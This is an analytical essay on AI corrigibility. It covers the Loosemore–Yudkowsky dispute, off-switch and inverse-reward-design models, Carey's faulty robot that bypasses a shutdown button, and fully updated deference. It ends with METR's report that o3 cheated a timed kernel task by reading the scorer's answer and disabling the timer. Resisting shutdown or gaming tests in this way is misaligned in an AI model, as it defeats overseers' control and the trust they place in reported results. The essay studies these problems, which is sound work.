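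Another participant compared the dispute to asking why aeroplanes crash, and argued that assuming the engineers made every obvious improvement doesn't explain much, so it is more useful to look for principles and draw up tests. A reader on Loosemore's side replied that anyone who wants to warn engineers about dangers they have missed has to assume the engineers know the obvious ones.

That reply is right about warnings, but the rule only lets us assume that designers attempt the fixes they know about, not that the fixes work. Approval as a score and approval as a condition differ by a few lines of code. Loosemore and Yudkowsky misunderstood each other about that difference while both were thinking carefully about safety, so designers doing their best could also confuse the two. Loosemore also answered that his paper didn't rely on patching any one failure, because a massive array of constraints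 would deal with the whole class of failures. This is a fair reply to the complaint about lists, but he claimed more than he had shown. Nobody had built such an array for an AI's motives, and the constraints could share an unnoticed fault.

A later commenter was hopeful because AI designers always work on control alongside intelligence, so a dangerous AI would require progress in intelligence to suddenly outrun progress in control. If both advance in small steps, designers will meet each failure while it is still small. Yudkowsky designed the smiley story to resist this argument, because his AI behaves well throughout development and goes wrong only once it is powerful. But a network that accepts pictures of faces would accept posters, and an AI could print posters long before it could build with molecules. Its designers might well find the walls covered with smiling faces. They could add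 posters to the training data as negative examples, but that would be the same kind of patch that failed the user of the Outcome Pump. Or they could investigate why the network had scored a picture as highly as a person.

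## People who know what evolution selected them for

Every machine in the dispute so far is imaginary, so neither side could observe one learning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. People are the closest existing case. Natural selection shaped human motives by favouring whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants. People now understand this well enough to teach it in schools, and they still use contraception. A couple who know the theory and decide not to have children don't usually feel that they have found a fault in themselves.

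The indifference extends well beyond contraception. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible could donate to sperm banks and father dozens of children without raising any of them. Very few men who understand natural selection donate for that reason. People do regret some of what their evolved tastes lead them to do, such as eating too much ice cream, but they regret it because they want to be healthy, not because they want more descendants.

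Under Loosemore's 2015 post, the commenter who told the story of Dantzig's diet thought it unreasonable to expect AI designs in general to recognize a mismatch between their goals and human values, or to change their goals if they did. As an example, the commenter wrote that people are happy to subvert the goals evolution was directing them towards in order to satisfy their own. The example supports only the claim about changing goals, since people did work out what natural selection favours.

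Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) use evolution for another purpose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would have huge tails. They expect it to be just as hard to predict what an AI will want after gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its score. The book's argument is about how a mismatch arises, while the commenter's is about what a mind does once it has noticed one, so an objection to the book's argument may not apply to the commenter's.

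### Where the comparison is weak

Evolution is an odd stand-in for a designer because it has no intentions; some genes spread and others didn't. Contraception shows that a mind can understand what its training rewarded and give that no weight. It is weaker evidence that a mind would ignore designers who had wishes and stated them forcefully.

Some people believe they have a maker with wishes, and some of them act on those wishes. The Catholic Church teaches that contraception is contrary to God's purpose for sex, and some Catholics refuse to use it for that reason. This looks like evidence for Loosemore, since a belief about a maker's purpose changes what they do. But they also love God, fear him, or think he is good, and the belief seems to affect their behavior through something they already care about. Someone who believed in a cruel or indifferent creator might see no reason to obey.

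People also have no single goal code. One comment in the 2015 thread observed that people show no sign of keeping the same goals for life, and that talk of utility functions disguises this. Another took Loosemore's view to be that nobody pursues any goal so rigidly that they would destroy the universe to achieve it. Someone answered that other goals, such as self-preservation, status and pleasure, might hold people back.

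People are a difficult example for Loosemore's expectation that context would correct a weak-constraint mind's plans. He counts all seven billion of them as such minds and could cite them in his favor, but they have plenty of context about evolution and it gives them no urge to have more children. Their many constraints include love, comfort, ambition and fear of debt, but not the aim of leaving as many descendants as they can. A mind can therefore have thousands of constraints without any of them referring to what shaped it.

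When a reader pointed out that humans can hold contradictory beliefs and still be intelligent enough to be dangerous, Loosemore answered that others had repeatedly warned him not to assume an AI would do something just because people do, and he agreed that this assumption was a real danger. The caution is reasonable, but it also applies to his use of seven billion people as examples of stable weak-constraint minds. If people are evidence that such minds are stable, they are also evidence about what such minds do when they learn where their motives came from.

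A better argument for him is that people revise their values when they think about them. The commenter who brought up evolution gave a personal example elsewhere in the thread. They had become much more ambivalent about video games after noticing parallels with wireheading, which is the direct stimulation of pleasure in the brain, as with the dopamine drip. But the commenter was already repelled by wireheading because it seemed hollow, and the comparison extended some of that dislike to games.

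Another participant in that discussion said that games stimulate abilities that evolved for hunting and fighting, far beyond the point where more practice would help anyone survive or reproduce. This person had doubts about indulging in such pleasures, but also thought people should not blindly maximize their evolutionary fitness. Both participants were testing some of their values against others, and neither adopted what selection favoured.

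A machine with many values might revise one of them in this way. If some of its other values concerned people's wishes, the protests could affect whether it does. The B001 machine described earlier has only one value, so it has no others to test it against.

### Whether training resembles evolution

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the book's use of evolution. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open the essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

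Barnett and colleagues accept that evolution and gradient descent both make repeated adjustments according to some measure of success, but object that the two adjust very different things. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts all the network's numbers directly. They compare evolution to training a learning program that then trains a network of its own. It would be no surprise if that network picked up quirks that were hard to predict from the original measure of success.

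They argue that training a network directly is more like what happens when a brain learns. For example, a person who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree. They conclude that "you do get what you train for."

Their point about the genome is good, and it weakens any argument that training must produce goals as far from its target as ice cream is from reproduction. The lending example is weaker. S.K., a critic who reposted the essay on LessWrong with comments between its paragraphs, answered that the claim fails for extramarital sex. As a more extreme case, S.K. cited Theodore Dreiser's *An American Tragedy*, a novel that draws on a real murder. Its main character gets his poor girlfriend pregnant while hoping to marry a richer woman, and has to choose between marriage, murder and scandal.

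This reply only partly succeeds. It shows that upbringing guides conduct less reliably than Barnett and colleagues claimed, but a man can do such things and still think them wrong, as his upbringing taught him. A stronger reply can start from another of S.K.'s remarks, that superintelligent humans would be easier to align than AIs because they would keep most human instincts. A child learns a culture's morals with the help of instincts, such as a wish to belong. A network may have nothing comparable, so the same lessons could affect it differently.

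S.K. also defends the comparison with evolution. People and animals pursue proxies, such as sex or the taste of food, that used to correlate with what selection favoured. S.K. expects AIs to pursue easily learned proxies too, and cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered users. Flattery earned likes, although it violated OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

If OpenAI's training rewarded likes, the flattery is consistent with the slogan that you get what you train for. Direct control over the whole network can bring an AI's goals closer to its training score, but it doesn't bring the score closer to what the designers intended. If the designers make a specification error, better training will reproduce it more faithfully.

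The essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter argued that people stopped trying to have as many children as possible once they became highly capable, because the proxy no longer matched evolution's target. The commenter added that less capable systems might show no such change, so its absence in current models proves little. Another commenter thought it hardly mattered whether an AI's preferences were alien, because people's preferences differ and are often selfish, so a superintelligent human would also be very dangerous.

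Barnett and colleagues therefore have an answer to the book but not to the 2015 commenter. They argue that an AI will usually acquire the preferences its training rewards, but not that an AI with different preferences would give them up after learning what its trainers had wanted.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The idea that someone can know a thing and remain unmoved is much older than AI. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never produces an action. It can correct a desire that rests on a false belief, as when someone stops wanting a fruit after learning that it isn't delicious. It can also show that a person has chosen the wrong means to an end. But Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. In the terms of this dispute, reason can find derivation errors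 but has no standard of its own for finding specification errors.

According to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief moves someone to act only when combined with a desire. The belief that it is raining leads a person to take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Michael Smith (1987) defended the theory in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* by arguing that beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit.

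Elizabeth Anscombe gave the usual illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both the list and the detective's notes include butter, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The man should change what is in the basket, and the detective should change the notes. A belief is like the detective's notes because it is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the person tries to make the world fit it.

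Smith made this more exact by asking what happens when someone perceives that *p* is not the case, where *p* is any statement about the world. A belief that *p* tends to disappear. A desire that *p* tends to persist, and disposes the person to make *p* true. He then argued in three steps:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
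3. To be in such a state is to have a desire.

It follows that a desire partly motivates every action done for a reason. Beliefs contribute by connecting the action to what the person desires.

The nanny whose goal is to produce a pattern of brain activity fits this account. When people scream, it drops any belief that they would welcome the drip, but it keeps the goal.

Something similar can happen in a person. A participant in the 2015 thread became afraid of a path after someone tried to rob them there. They reasoned that they had been unlucky and that the path was as safe as any other, but the fear went away only after they forced themselves to keep using it. Their belief did lead them to work on the fear, presumably because they didn't want to keep avoiding a safe place.

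### Whether recognizing a reason can be enough

Smith's argument leaves open where a desire comes from. In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Thomas Nagel (1970) accepted that whenever someone acts on a reason, we can say they had a desire, but he denied that the desire must come first. Some desires simply arise, as hunger does, while others result from recognizing a reason. Someone who sees that they will be in pain next year unless they visit a dentist may want to go because of that future pain, even if they feel no urge to go now.

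John McDowell (1978), in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?*, denied that a virtuous person and an indifferent one could see a situation in exactly the same way and differ only because one has an extra desire. He thought the virtuous person's view of the situation can be enough to explain what they do, and that someone who remains unmoved doesn't fully share that view. Applied to the nanny, this would challenge the point both sides agree on, because it implies that a machine that went ahead with the drip would not fully understand the protests. The machine could still predict the protests and plan around them, so the people protesting would be no safer.

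Christine Korsgaard made a different objection in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). People sometimes fail to do even what would achieve their own goals. A depressed person may want to recover, know that a medicine would help, and still not take it. Most of us would say this person has a reason to take it. Korsgaard argued that a reason must be able to motivate people only insofar as those people are rational. This is a good answer to the claim that the nanny's indifference proves it has no reason to respect its makers' wishes.

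Even if all three philosophers are right that recognizing a reason can motivate someone without a prior desire, the charge against the disaster stories still needs the further claim that designers' wishes are a reason for any rational agent, whatever it already cares about. That claim is hard to believe. Parents might have a child so that someone will take over the farm. The child can understand this perfectly and become a musician without making any mistake in reasoning. If designers built a machine to murder people, few would say that the designers' wishes gave it a reason to murder.

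Nagel and Korsgaard offer better candidates for universal reasons. Nagel argued that other people's interests give everyone reasons to act, and Korsgaard later argued that anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity in others as well as in themselves. A machine that recognized such reasons would have to consider everyone on the drip, whether or not they helped write its code. It would need a reason to respect people's refusal, not just a reason to prevent pain, because the drip prevents pain.

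This defense would require Loosemore to give up his claim that the argument needs no premise about human values. It would also do little to protect builders, because a machine that recognized none of these reasons might be irrational by Korsgaard's standard and still be extremely good at achieving its goal.

Hume's view doesn't prove the defenders' case either, because even if every action requires a desire, some minds might acquire new desires by reasoning. Defenders can say that the B001 machine won't, but they know this from its design rather than from Hume's view.

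### A drive to seek the truth

Nagel's view resembles the suggestion in the 2015 thread that a drive to seek the truth would make an AI care about real benevolence. One commenter developed this suggestion, arguing that an AI with contradictory beliefs would be bad at achieving its goals, so a powerful one would need to seek the truth about many things. The commenter asked whether the AI's other goals would necessarily override that search, and added that builders might need a "firewall" to stop an AI acting on "intrinsically motivating ideas", if there are any.

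Evolutionary biologists have a strong drive to learn the truth about natural selection, and they know what it favours, but nobody expects them to have larger families as a result. The main difficulty is whether any truth about benevolence would make an AI benevolent. It would have to be true that benevolence is worth pursuing whatever one's goals are, and learning this would have to be enough to motivate the AI. Philosophers dispute both claims.

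The commenter who had brought up evolution raised a more practical doubt. Engineers have built many systems that work toward a result, the commenter wrote, but none whose goal is truth. The commenter could easily picture a thermostat turned up as far as it would go, but had only a very vague idea of how to make one measure truth instead of temperature. A more modest project would be to build a machine that needs to know one particular truth, what its makers want, to achieve its own goal.

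## The robot that treats its stated objective as evidence

A machine that needs to know what people want has a reason to listen when they object to its plans. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes how strong that reason is. The paper responds to Omohundro's claim that advanced AIs will resist being turned off. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote it, had summed up the reason for such resistance as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot in the paper has a different sort of goal. It tries to make things go as well as possible for one person by that person's own standard, and it starts out unsure what that standard is.

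### The off-switch game

The robot is considering a single action with some value U to the person. It doesn't know U, but it has beliefs about how likely each value is. It moves first and has three choices. It can act at once without consulting the person, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the off switch.

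A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones. Its incentive to wait, compared with the best it could do alone, is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average, weighted by the robot's beliefs. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

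| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats the next best choice by 6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person is perfectly rational, this margin, Δ, is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks a good result and a bad result are both possible.

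The proof also covers very confident robots. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts Russell's example of Rob, an assistant who could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so he is 90 per cent sure that she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If he asks first, there is a 90 per cent chance that she agrees to a booking worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. Rob should therefore ask, though he gains only 0.5 on average.

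Loosemore expected any intelligent machine to behave much like this. When the person objects, the robot concludes that its estimate of U was too high and accepts the shutdown as the better result. But the robot's deference depends on two conditions, and either one is easy to remove from the model.

A robot that is sure the action is worth 10 gets 10 by acting and 10 by waiting for approval from a person who never makes mistakes, so Δ is zero and the robot has no reason to prefer waiting. If it thinks there is any chance that the person will wrongly say no, it does better by acting.

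Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a robot that is uncertain about U but treats the person's use of the switch as a chance event unrelated to U, like a lightning strike. If *q* is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, waiting is worth *q* × E[U]. Because *q* is between 0 and 1, this is never more than the larger of E[U] and zero, so the robot never gains by waiting. The nanny whose goal code measures a pattern of brain activity is in the same position, since people's refusal gives it no information about U.

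### How good the person's judgment has to be

People make mistakes, and a robot that serves them has to allow for this. In the example above, let the person give the wrong answer with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 + 0.4 × *p* × (−20) = 6 − 14*p*

which falls to zero at *p* = 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Past that point the robot does better by switching itself off. Nobody need worry about that, but a more optimistic robot has a different fallback. If it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11*p*, so it goes ahead without asking once the person's error rate passes 18 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, an error rate of 2 per cent is enough.

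Neth points out that even if Alice answers correctly, a noisy channel might make Rob sometimes take a "no" for a "yes", or the reverse. With the hotel figures, a 1.2 per cent chance of mishearing her cancels the half-point gain from asking, and if the chance is any higher, Rob should book the room without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered some such overrides acceptable. They imagined a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and thought it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. In their calculations, they assumed that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped that assumption and showed that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, five statistics determine what the robot will do.

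A superintelligent machine might well rate any one person's judgment poorly, but the amount of protest in Loosemore's story still matters. If each person is wrong 40 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 people is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, and a majority of the human race practically never. A robot built to serve people's preferences would have to take a worldwide outcry very seriously, unless it had some reason to think that everyone was making the same mistake.

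Designers can't rely on making the robot as unsure as possible about its objective. It would nearly always defer to people, but it would have little idea which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from, which suggests that the incentive to defer is harder to maintain in the complicated settings where people would most want it.

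### Reading a reward function in context

The off-switch robot learns from how a person responds to its proposal. Designers usually give a robot a reward function, a rule that assigns points to outcomes, before it proposes anything. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat this function as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it based on the situations the designer had in mind.

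In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function covers only those. It has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally will drive through any lava it meets.

Call the reward function that Alice wrote *s*, the one that would capture what she really wants *t*, and the environment she wrote it for *M*. The robot begins with a model of how designers choose:

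P(*s* | *t*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × V(*s*, *t*, *M*))

Here V is the score, by the true reward *t*, of what a robot would do in *M* if it pursued *s*. The number β stands for how good Alice is at designing rewards. In words, she is more likely to write a function if obeying it in *M* would have given her what she wanted there. The robot then turns the model round by Bayes' rule:

P(*t* | *s*, *M*) ∝ P(*s* | *t*, *M*) × P(*t*)

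where P(*t*) is what it believed about her wishes before it saw *s*. The sign ∝ hides some hard work. To get actual probabilities, the robot has to compare *s* with all the other functions Alice could have written, and for each of those it has to work out how a robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations.

One candidate for *t* might give lava no weight while another penalises it heavily. *M* contained no lava, so Alice's function would have produced equally good behaviour there whichever candidate is right. Her omission of a lava penalty is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind lava, and under the formula the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

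This kind of doubt doesn't change behaviour by itself. Suppose the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes the average will cross the lava just as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot cautious. It samples reward functions from its beliefs and judges each path by the one that scores it lowest, so it goes around the lava.

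They tested the method in Lavaland, a set of simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as before, and the researchers counted how often each robot entered a lava square. In the simplest version, the robot could sense lava as a separate category, and the robot that reasoned about its reward function reliably avoided it. Another version tested for reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designer didn't want. Two sensors had always given matching readings in training, but on some new squares one indicated the target and the other indicated grass. The literal robot was liable to head for these squares, while the reasoning robot went to a target that both sensors indicated.

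A harder version described each square to the robot with 50 numbers and gave it no category for lava. The robot still avoided lava when its reward came directly from those numbers. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label a lava square as the target.

Lavaland is a very small world, and a formula stood in for the human designer. The method also has a drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. A robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will avoid "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava. The robot also can't work out what its designer wants if none of the reward functions it considers comes close to the true one, no matter how much it reasons.

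The experiment undercuts the earlier contrast between Loosemore's goal statement, which a machine has to interpret, and his opponents' scoring function, which seemed to need no interpretation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their robot to a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" and concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. A robot can evidently interpret a table of numbers in the same way. If such a robot were given the B001 test from the earlier example and knew that its makers wrote the test when no drip was possible, it would have no grounds for ruling out B002.

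### Robots with the wrong model of people

All these results assume that the robot has the right idea of how people's wishes relate to their behaviour. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers get that part wrong. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the Berkeley group's name for games in which a robot serves a person whose preferences it has to learn.)

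In Carey's game, the person's preferences depend on a hidden number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot doesn't know θ, but the person does and gives the robot instructions. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

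The faulty robot thinks that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. It also assumes that people occasionally give random instructions, so when the person tells it to take the safe action, it can only conclude that the instruction was random. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can hope to gain from all the other cases combined.

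Adding an instruction to shut down makes no difference, because the faulty robot weighs that instruction in the same way. Carey then supposed that the programmers force the robot to obey the instruction, whatever the robot has calculated. The person can now direct a sound robot to the safe action and shut down a faulty one, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This is close to what Loosemore wanted when he put the checking code in the most secure place available. But the faulty robot will bypass the point where the button takes effect if it can.

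Carey tried two repairs. The first was a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a correctly built robot shut itself down, so it is useless. The second was a reward equal to what the robot would have earned by carrying on. This works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit. Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", which should be a small module that programmers can verify separately and that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

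Carey's faulty robot has much in common with the nanny. It is unsure of its objective, hears the instructions, and allows for error, yet it carries on. It doubts θ but not the formula around θ, and the mistake is in the formula.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found a less extreme form of the problem. They compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders as clues to what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. If the second robot's model of the person is right, it does at least as well as the first on average, and better if the person ever gives a poor order. However, in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that a person might care about, the second robot followed fewer orders the more it learned, until it obeyed only those that were already the best choice.

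When Milli and colleagues left some of the features a person cared about out of the robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and people could be better off with one that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features had a milder effect and made the robot more obedient. In a simple example they give, three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the robot's two features. Whatever weight the person gives each feature, the middle action is never the single best one, so the robot will never follow an order to take it. A nanny that could represent human preferences only as a taste for more or less pleasure would have a similar problem when people who plainly liked pleasure refused the drip, because no setting of its model would make sense of their refusal.

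As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggested that the robot obey for a trial period, ten orders in their test, and check how many its model can explain. If the model explains too few, the robot should keep obeying. When its model was missing features, the robot did better with this check than without it. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose model gives a good action and a bad one the same label. This robot predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely.

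### When the robot has learned all it can

In *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky raised a different difficulty that applies even if the robot reasons perfectly. An AI that defers because it has something to learn may stop deferring once it has learned it.

Suppose the AI is considering three goals, each equally likely to be the one people really have. People know which goal is theirs and would pursue it fairly well by themselves. Some invented scores, measured against people's real goal, illustrate what the AI might do.

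| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the goals now and pursue it | 33 |
| Aim for a compromise between all three | 40 |
| Let people shut it down and pursue the goal themselves | 70 |
| Watch people until the right goal is clear, then pursue it | 100 |

If the AI had only the first three policies, it would accept shutdown, because people's knowledge makes up for their being less capable. With the fourth available, it has no use for the shutdown and has a reason to prevent one today, since it can't carry out the plan if people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this weakness in their own model, the off-switch game, where the person's decision is the only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide.

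The obvious repair, making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people, contradicts its reason for accepting shutdown. It accepted shutdown only because it expected people to act well by the right goal, and if they do, watching them must reveal something about that goal. Yudkowsky also considered doubts that no observation could settle. The AI would average over the possibilities, as the expected-reward robot does with lava, and from then on behave as if it had a fixed utility function.

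None of this is alarming if one of the three goals is the right one. The AI would learn what people want and be very good at providing it, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would solve the larger problem. The danger is that the list leaves out the right goal. The AI will then settle on whichever wrong goal best fits the evidence, and after that it will treat protests much as Carey's faulty robot does. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this point with a joke in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). People celebrate because they have built an AI that optimizes their preferences and not its own, and it announces that it will tile the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. The AI is uncertain and willing to learn about the colour, but not about whether to make paperclips.

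*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there is a limit to what a robot can infer from watching people. If the same action is best under two different goals, the robot can't be certain which goal a person has from seeing them take it, even if the person acts near-perfectly. Someone who takes flour from a cupboard might be making bread or a cake, and a robot that thought the two equally likely would still think so afterwards. But the robot could gain by asking, so a limit on what it learns from watching doesn't necessarily limit its deference, which depends on whether people can still supply something it can't get elsewhere.

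In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI studied a version of the off-switch game in which each side knows something the other doesn't. In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. They proved that if the person's information adds nothing to the AI's, the pair can do as well as possible with an AI that never waits for approval. If the AI's information adds nothing to the person's, they can do as well as possible with an AI that always waits.

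Between these extremes the results are odd. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
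|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse when she has version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree when she has version 2.0, where it is +2. This averages 1 over all four cases. The pair does better if the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, which averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So even an assistant that has exactly her goals and knows she is perfectly rational will sometimes act without asking her.

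If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always defer to her, and she could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues showed that partial remedies, such as letting the AI send a few more messages or giving the person more information, sometimes make the AI defer less.

The assistant in this example does her no harm, because it shares her payoffs. But she would see the same thing, an AI acting without permission, if it had the wrong payoffs and was just as sure of itself.

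Neth found a further gap that bears directly on Loosemore's argument. The case for deferring resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, according to which free information never makes an agent's decisions worse on average. The theorem applies to an agent that is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that an advanced AI shouldn't be certain of this, because exact revision is computationally intractable and because any physical system can malfunction. An agent that admits this possibility can sometimes be rational to refuse free information. Loosemore had assumed that a machine aware of its own fallibility would be readier to stop and consult people. In Neth's analysis the same awareness can be a reason not to ask. (Neth also shows that an AI with a special aversion to worst cases may avoid information, which is awkward, since caution of that sort is what kept the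 Lavaland robot out of the lava.)

### What the robot does not doubt

These robots show that an AI does not have to treat its goal code as the final authority on what it should do. The Lavaland robot has a reward function with no penalty for lava, understands it perfectly, and concludes that its designer probably left something out. Loosemore was right that builders can make a machine that responds to a mismatch this way, and right to complain about stories in which nobody tries to build one.

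The robots do not support his claim that intelligence alone would produce this response. In each model, a designer made the robot's score depend on what a person wants. The robot may be unsure what the person wants, but it is already built to serve those wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this criticism of the off-switch result. The result holds only for an AI that is already trying to optimize a human's utility function, and the paper calls getting an AI to do that "a difficult open problem". Bensinger and Furcas had said much the same about the nanny.

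More intelligence can even make a robot less deferential. A robot that learns faster will stop needing to ask sooner, and one that knows more has less to gain from anyone's opinion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for a robot to keep deferring: it has well-calibrated doubt about its objective, people's interventions are a good enough guide to that objective, and it has no other source of the same information. For a superintelligence, the third condition would probably fail first.

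Some researchers have therefore tried to make a robot's acceptance of shutdown depend less on what it has left to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't vary with the task. Non-Archimedean utilities rank some things so far above others that no amount of the lower-ranked things can outweigh the higher. Builders could use such a ranking to make a stop command work as a strict condition while keeping it inside the scoring function. *Corrigibility Transformation* modifies any given goal so that the AI accepts updates. Both approaches still require someone to design the AI to accept shutdown or updates.

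Yudkowsky thought that for an AI to defer to people out of doubt, it would need something stranger than ordinary uncertainty. It would have to believe that its conclusions about its own goal will be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including people's disagreement, and that shutting down is therefore the best thing it can do. He compared this to a puzzle in which Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. An AI with that belief would closely resemble what Loosemore thought any superintelligence must be, a machine that treats its own fallibility as a reason to stop. Yudkowsky considered this a possible research direction but knew of no way to formalize it.

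## Language models that know a shortcut is unwanted and take it

To make a language model, a developer trains a neural network to predict text, most of it written by people, and the network learns a great deal about what people mean and want. The developer then trains it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The model's goal code is whatever this process leaves in the network's numbers. Nobody writes it as a formula, with or without doubt about the goals, and nobody can read it as they could read B001.

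Such a model is nothing like the logic-based designs that Loosemore blamed, and researchers can ask it about its plans, which nobody could do with the nanny. It also differs from earlier systems that found unwanted shortcuts. An AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners did not know what the objects in the game represented, so it could not know that it was playing in a way nobody intended. The dispute is about what a system does with its understanding of human intent, so having that understanding does not by itself refute the older risk arguments, though people sometimes say it does.

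### What o3 answered about its own plan

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that it gave programming and research tasks to OpenAI's model o3. One task was to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring system worked out the correct answer, then ran and timed o3's program and compared its output with that answer. o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer and returned it. It also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it seemed almost infinitely fast.

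METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks where it had cheated, o3 reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, RE-Bench, and on one task there o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that this was because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder. People had done the same tasks with a cash incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. (People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.)

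o3's "no" is weaker evidence than it looks. METR asked a pointed question after o3 had already produced the plan, and a model can judge a plan correctly when it reads it without that judgment having played any part in making it. The model's reasoning before it acts is a better guide. METR built a classifier to look for cheating in o3's reasoning text, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR then read the reasoning that the classifier had flagged and confirmed that o3 had been thinking about how to cheat. That rules out an accident, but a model can plan a shortcut without considering whether anyone would object to it. METR also thought o3 might treat some tests as a game in which unusual solutions are part of the challenge.

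### Tests that contradict the instructions

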